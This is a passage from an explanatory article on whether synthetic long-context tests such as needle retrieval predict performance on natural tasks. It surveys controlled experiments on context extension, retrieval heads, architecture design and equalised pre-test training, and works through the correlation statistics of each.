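| More training on short general text | +5 | +6 | +6 |
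| Training on needle problems only | +30 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, which is the result the developer hopes for, both long-document scores rise and the quiz score shows no sign of a general improvement. In the third row, all the scores rise by about the same amount, as they would if the model had become better overall. In the last row, the model has probably learned a trick that works only on needle problems.

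The second row is weaker evidence than the first, though it looks as good, because losing access to distant text would hurt any task that needs it. A developer who claims that the benchmarks share a narrower skill, such as telling the right passage from similar wrong ones, needs to test that claim with a narrower change to the model.

The changes in the needle and report scores correlate at 0.80 across the four rows, although two of the rows provide no evidence of a shared skill. With so few versions, it is better to look at each change separately.

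More questions help here in a way that they don't in a correlation across models. If two versions of a model disagree on 25 of 100 questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of about 5 points, so a rise of 9 could still be chance. With 1,000 questions and the same rate of disagreement, the standard error is 1.6 points. The quiz has to be long too, or it could miss a general improvement of several points. But a second training run with a different random seed would also give somewhat different scores, and only repeated runs can show by how much.

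### One base model and ten ways to extend it

Lu, Yan and colleagues (2024), in *A Controlled Study on Long Context Extension and Generalization in LLMs*, extended the context window of one model, LLaMA2-7B, from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens with each of ten methods. Three methods changed only how the model handles positions or which parts of the text it attends to, without changing its weights. The other seven also involved further training on a common set of long texts.

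Lu and colleagues tested whether perplexity predicts performance on tasks. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token of real text. At a perplexity of 6, the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens. Earlier studies had suggested that perplexity is not consistently related to performance on long tasks. In this experiment, versions with lower perplexity generally did better, and Lu and colleagues suspect that the earlier studies missed the relation because they lacked the controls used here.

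The paper reports no correlation coefficients, but its results for the ten versions are enough to calculate Spearman's rho. LongBench is a collection of mostly natural tasks. The last column is for a classification task with many worked examples in the prompt.

| Measure | LongBench | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity at 32,000 tokens (sign reversed) | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Needle test | 0.77 | 0.33 |
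| RULER at 32,000 tokens | 0.90 | 0.65 |

Model size and original training can't explain the 0.90 correlation, because they were the same for all ten versions. Completing lines of code, the LongBench task with the shortest inputs, serves as a rough control. Its scores correlate with RULER at −0.64, and all seven versions with further training lost 11 to 19 points on it, which counts against a general improvement.

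But much of the 0.90 correlation reflects whether a method works at all. Four of the ten versions did worse on LongBench than the original model, which saw only shortened inputs, and the same four had the lowest RULER scores. Among the other six, RULER correlates with LongBench at 0.58. Perplexity correlates with LongBench at 0.07, or at 0.29 using the slightly different perplexities in another table of the paper. Six versions are too few to rule out a relation, especially with the worst ones left out, but the experiment provides little evidence about whether these measures can distinguish between two methods that both work.

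One version, which attends only to the first few tokens and the nearest 4,000, also shows how perplexity can mislead. Its perplexity at 32,000 tokens was 6.71, not far from the best (5.79), because nearby text is usually enough to predict the next word. But it could not reliably find needles further back.

### When the synthetic score stops moving

*CoPE* tests a much smaller change. Llama-3-8B represents each token's position with a set of signals that rotate at different speeds. The slowest don't complete a single turn within the 8,000 or so tokens of the model's original training inputs, so longer texts produce values that didn't occur in that training. It compares three versions trained on the same data, with inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. One kept the standard signals, one removed the slowest abruptly, and one faded them out gradually.

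The three versions differed by less than one point on five short-input benchmarks, including MMLU and school arithmetic, so general capability was nearly constant. The next table gives their scores on longer inputs. Each cell lists the score at 64,000 tokens, then the score at 128,000.

| Task | Standard | Abrupt removal | Gradual fading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain needle test | 99.7, 91.0 | 99.3, 89.3 | 99.7, 94.0 |
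| Needle test with decoys | 96.0, 54.3 | 89.3, 63.3 | 99.7, 59.7 |
| Questions on retrieved passages | 62.8, 53.4 | 59.7, 62.1 | 63.2, 56.8 |
| Summarising | 11.1, 6.3 | 6.9, 9.3 | 30.9, 27.9 |

The plain needle test is saturated at 64,000 tokens, yet the version with gradual fading scores nearly three times as high as the standard version on summarising. The paper concludes that synthetic tasks are poor proxies for real performance.

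Its own figures can be read more favourably for the harder test. Abrupt removal comes last at 64,000 tokens and first at 128,000 on both the needle test with decoys and the questions about retrieved passages. The two tasks also rank all three versions in the same order at each length. General capability can't explain this reversal, since the models are the same at both lengths. A shared retrieval skill could, and it would also fit the different order for summarising at 128,000 tokens. However, two random orders of three versions match one time in six, so they would match at both lengths one time in 36, and this is one of many pairs of tasks in the paper. The pattern is worth testing on more versions, but it doesn't establish a link.

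### Whether synthetic training changes the same parts of a model

Two scores can rise together for different reasons inside the model. In *Understanding Synthetic Context Extension via Retrieval Heads*, Zhao, Yin and Durrett (2024) therefore also examined the mechanism. They trained two small models, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, to handle contexts of 32,000 tokens, on either real examples of a task or several synthetic imitations of them. Some imitations kept natural sentences, some replaced names with random codes, and the most artificial contained only lists or dictionaries of four-character strings.

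The next table gives Llama's scores on the real tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1 that measures overlap with the correct answer.

| Training data | Finding one fact | Combining three facts | Citing sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| Strings only | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Best synthetic version | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.79 |
| Real examples | 0.83 | 0.45 | 0.81 |

Training on the best synthetic data worked almost as well as training on real examples for two tasks, but barely helped on the third. More realistic data wasn't always better. When the task was to find one fact, training on the most realistic synthetic data gave a score of 0.31, worse than the score without training.

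To explain these differences, Zhao and colleagues examined the model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier tokens the model draws on. When the model writes a token of the answer, some heads attend most strongly to that same token in the document. A head's retrieval score is the share of the answer's tokens for which it does this, and any head with a score above zero counts as a retrieval head.

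For the task of combining three facts, the model trained on real examples had 129 retrieval heads. The model trained on a realistic imitation had 112, of which 76% were among the 129, and the one trained on strings had 74, of which 82% were among the 129. Models generally did better on the real task when their retrieval scores from synthetic training more closely resembled those from real training. But models with equally similar scores differed widely in performance, so using the right heads was not enough to ensure good performance.

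In a further experiment, the researchers ran a synthetically trained model on a real task and replaced the output of some of its heads with the output of the same heads in the model trained on real examples. When the synthetic training had used strings and the task was to find one fact, replacing heads that both models used for retrieval raised the score from 0.48 to 0.73, while replacing the same number of random heads gave 0.50. The synthetic training had apparently changed relevant heads without making them work well on real text. Across the 17 comparisons for Llama, however, replacing the shared heads did better than both alternatives only 11 times, and in one case replacing random heads did much better (0.70 against 0.51).

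This is evidence of a shared mechanism, which benchmark scores alone cannot provide. But the mechanism may not be specific to one task. In Llama, the retrieval scores for finding one fact and for combining three had a similarity of 0.84, on a scale where 1 means identical proportions. Real tasks and their synthetic versions mostly had similarities above 0.66. So a natural task may share at least as much of its mechanism with another natural task as with its synthetic version. Citing sources used a more distinct set of heads, with similarities of 0.44 and 0.59 to the other two tasks.

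### Architectures trained with equal compute

Designers of new architectures have used synthetic tasks in a similar way, because training a full language model for every idea costs too much. *Mechanistic Design and Scaling of Hybrid Architectures* (Poli, Thomas et al., 2024) introduces a set of tests called MAD, each of which takes minutes. In these tests, a tiny model learns to recall pairs of symbols, copy selected symbols while ignoring noise, or compress a sequence into a single token. The comparison gives the architectures equal amounts of internal memory, since a larger memory would make recall easier.

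The team then trained more than 500 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and compared architectures at equal compute budgets. Architectures that did better on the small tests tended to have lower perplexity on real text, especially within one class of architecture. The best new designs, which mixed several kinds of layer, lowered perplexity by up to 20% for the same compute.

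Comparing architectures at equal compute removes the most obvious common cause, but their general capability can still differ. An architecture that learns more from the same compute will probably do better at almost everything, and perplexity on broad text is close to a measure of general capability. The correlation therefore supports using MAD for its purpose, which is to find good architectures with little compute, but it doesn't show that the recall test predicts natural recall tasks in particular.

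*Zoology* (2023) comes closer to that. It compared 17 language models, some based on attention and others on gated convolutions, which process long texts with less computation. The convolution models predicted real text less well, and differences in recalling information from earlier in the text accounted for 82% of the gap. On this recall, an attention model with 70 million parameters beat a convolution model with 1.4 billion. A model 20 times larger is normally more capable in general, so the result suggests that the convolution models have a specific weakness in recall.

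The researchers designed a synthetic task that requires recall in the way real text does, and used what they learned from it to add a little attention to the convolution models. The best of these hybrids closed 97.4% of the gap. A change aimed at one skill thus improved the prediction of real text, and the researchers had already found from natural text that this skill accounted for most of the problem.

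### Giving every model the same preparation

Experiments on one base model can't show why finished models differ. One possible reason is that some developers train on material much like a benchmark and others don't. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) argued that this can make one model family look better than another. They proposed training every model on the same examples of a task before testing.

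Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, took 61 open models and 24 benchmarks and trained a separate version of each model for each benchmark before testing it, 1,464 versions in all. The average Kendall's tau between benchmarks rose from 0.52 to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs. After the training, the first principal component accounted for 86% of the variance.

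If the scores were jointly normal, those values of tau would correspond to Pearson correlations of about 0.73 and 0.93. In a one-factor model with equal loadings, the share of each benchmark's variance not explained by the common factor would fall from 27% to 7%. Much of what looks like a special strength in these models may therefore come from practice. The models ranged widely in size, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. This raises both correlations, but it doesn't explain the increase because both were measured on the same models.

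Unequal practice can also hide a link specific to one subject. Before the extra training, the two mathematics benchmarks agreed with each other no better than with benchmarks in other subjects (0.55 against an average of 0.57). Afterwards, they agreed more with each other (0.84) than with benchmarks in other subjects (0.72). This is only one pair of benchmarks, but a real mathematical skill would produce this pattern once differences in practice no longer obscured it.

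None of the 24 benchmarks is a synthetic task with planted answers, but a developer could apply the method to one. The developer would train every model on the same needle problems before the needle test, and on the same report questions before the natural test, then recompute the partial correlation. If the correlation disappears, it came either from familiarity with the formats or from a skill that brief training can supply. Either difference between models would still matter to a buyer who uses them without this extra training.

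The choice of training examples can change the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) trained one mathematics model separately on 1,000 examples from each of several datasets, and its accuracy on a set of competition problems varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. They train the model by reinforcement learning, first on that example and then on the benchmark's own questions, where they reward answers that match the model's most common answer.

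Reasoning-trained variants of a 7-billion-parameter model beat the base model by an average of 27 points in ordinary testing. When all the models received the same preparation before testing, the gap almost vanished, although a variant trained on a stronger model's answers kept an advantage. Wang and Heckel attribute many reported gains to familiarity with the task. But their preparation was reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, much like the training of several variants, so it may also have taught the base model some of the same skill. Equal preparation alone can't separate these two explanations.

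### Other base models and other differences

A change meant for one skill often affects others. One method in the experiment by Lu and colleagues raised perplexity from 6.6 to 12.8 on texts of only 2,000 tokens, so it had damaged the model even at lengths well within its original range. Several control tasks are safer than one, because a researcher who looked only at code completion would conclude that every version with further training had become weaker in general, even though some improved on most of the natural language tasks.

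The effect can also depend on the base model. Position interpolation, which squeezes the positions of a long text into the range the model was trained on, scored 57.7 on RULER at 32,000 tokens with LLaMA2-7B, close to the best result. It scored only 4.8 with the smaller Phi-2, where the best method scored 32.1. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, training on strings was almost the best synthetic option for finding one fact with Llama (0.48 against 0.49), but one of the worst with Mistral (0.16 against 0.31). Developers should therefore repeat the experiment on base models from different families, and count each base model, not each altered version, as an independent observation.

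Even if the same change improves both tasks in every base model, the synthetic score may not help to rank released models. Suppose training on long documents always raises both scores, but released models differ so little in how much of it they received that it accounts for only 2% of the variance in each score. It then adds 0.02 to the correlation between the scores, raising it from 0.765 to 0.785 in the running example. An experiment could easily detect the shared skill even though a comparison of released models would almost certainly miss it.

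Conversely, if developers who train on long documents also tend to buy financial data, the needle score will help predict how well finished models answer questions about company reports, even though better retrieval might not improve those answers.
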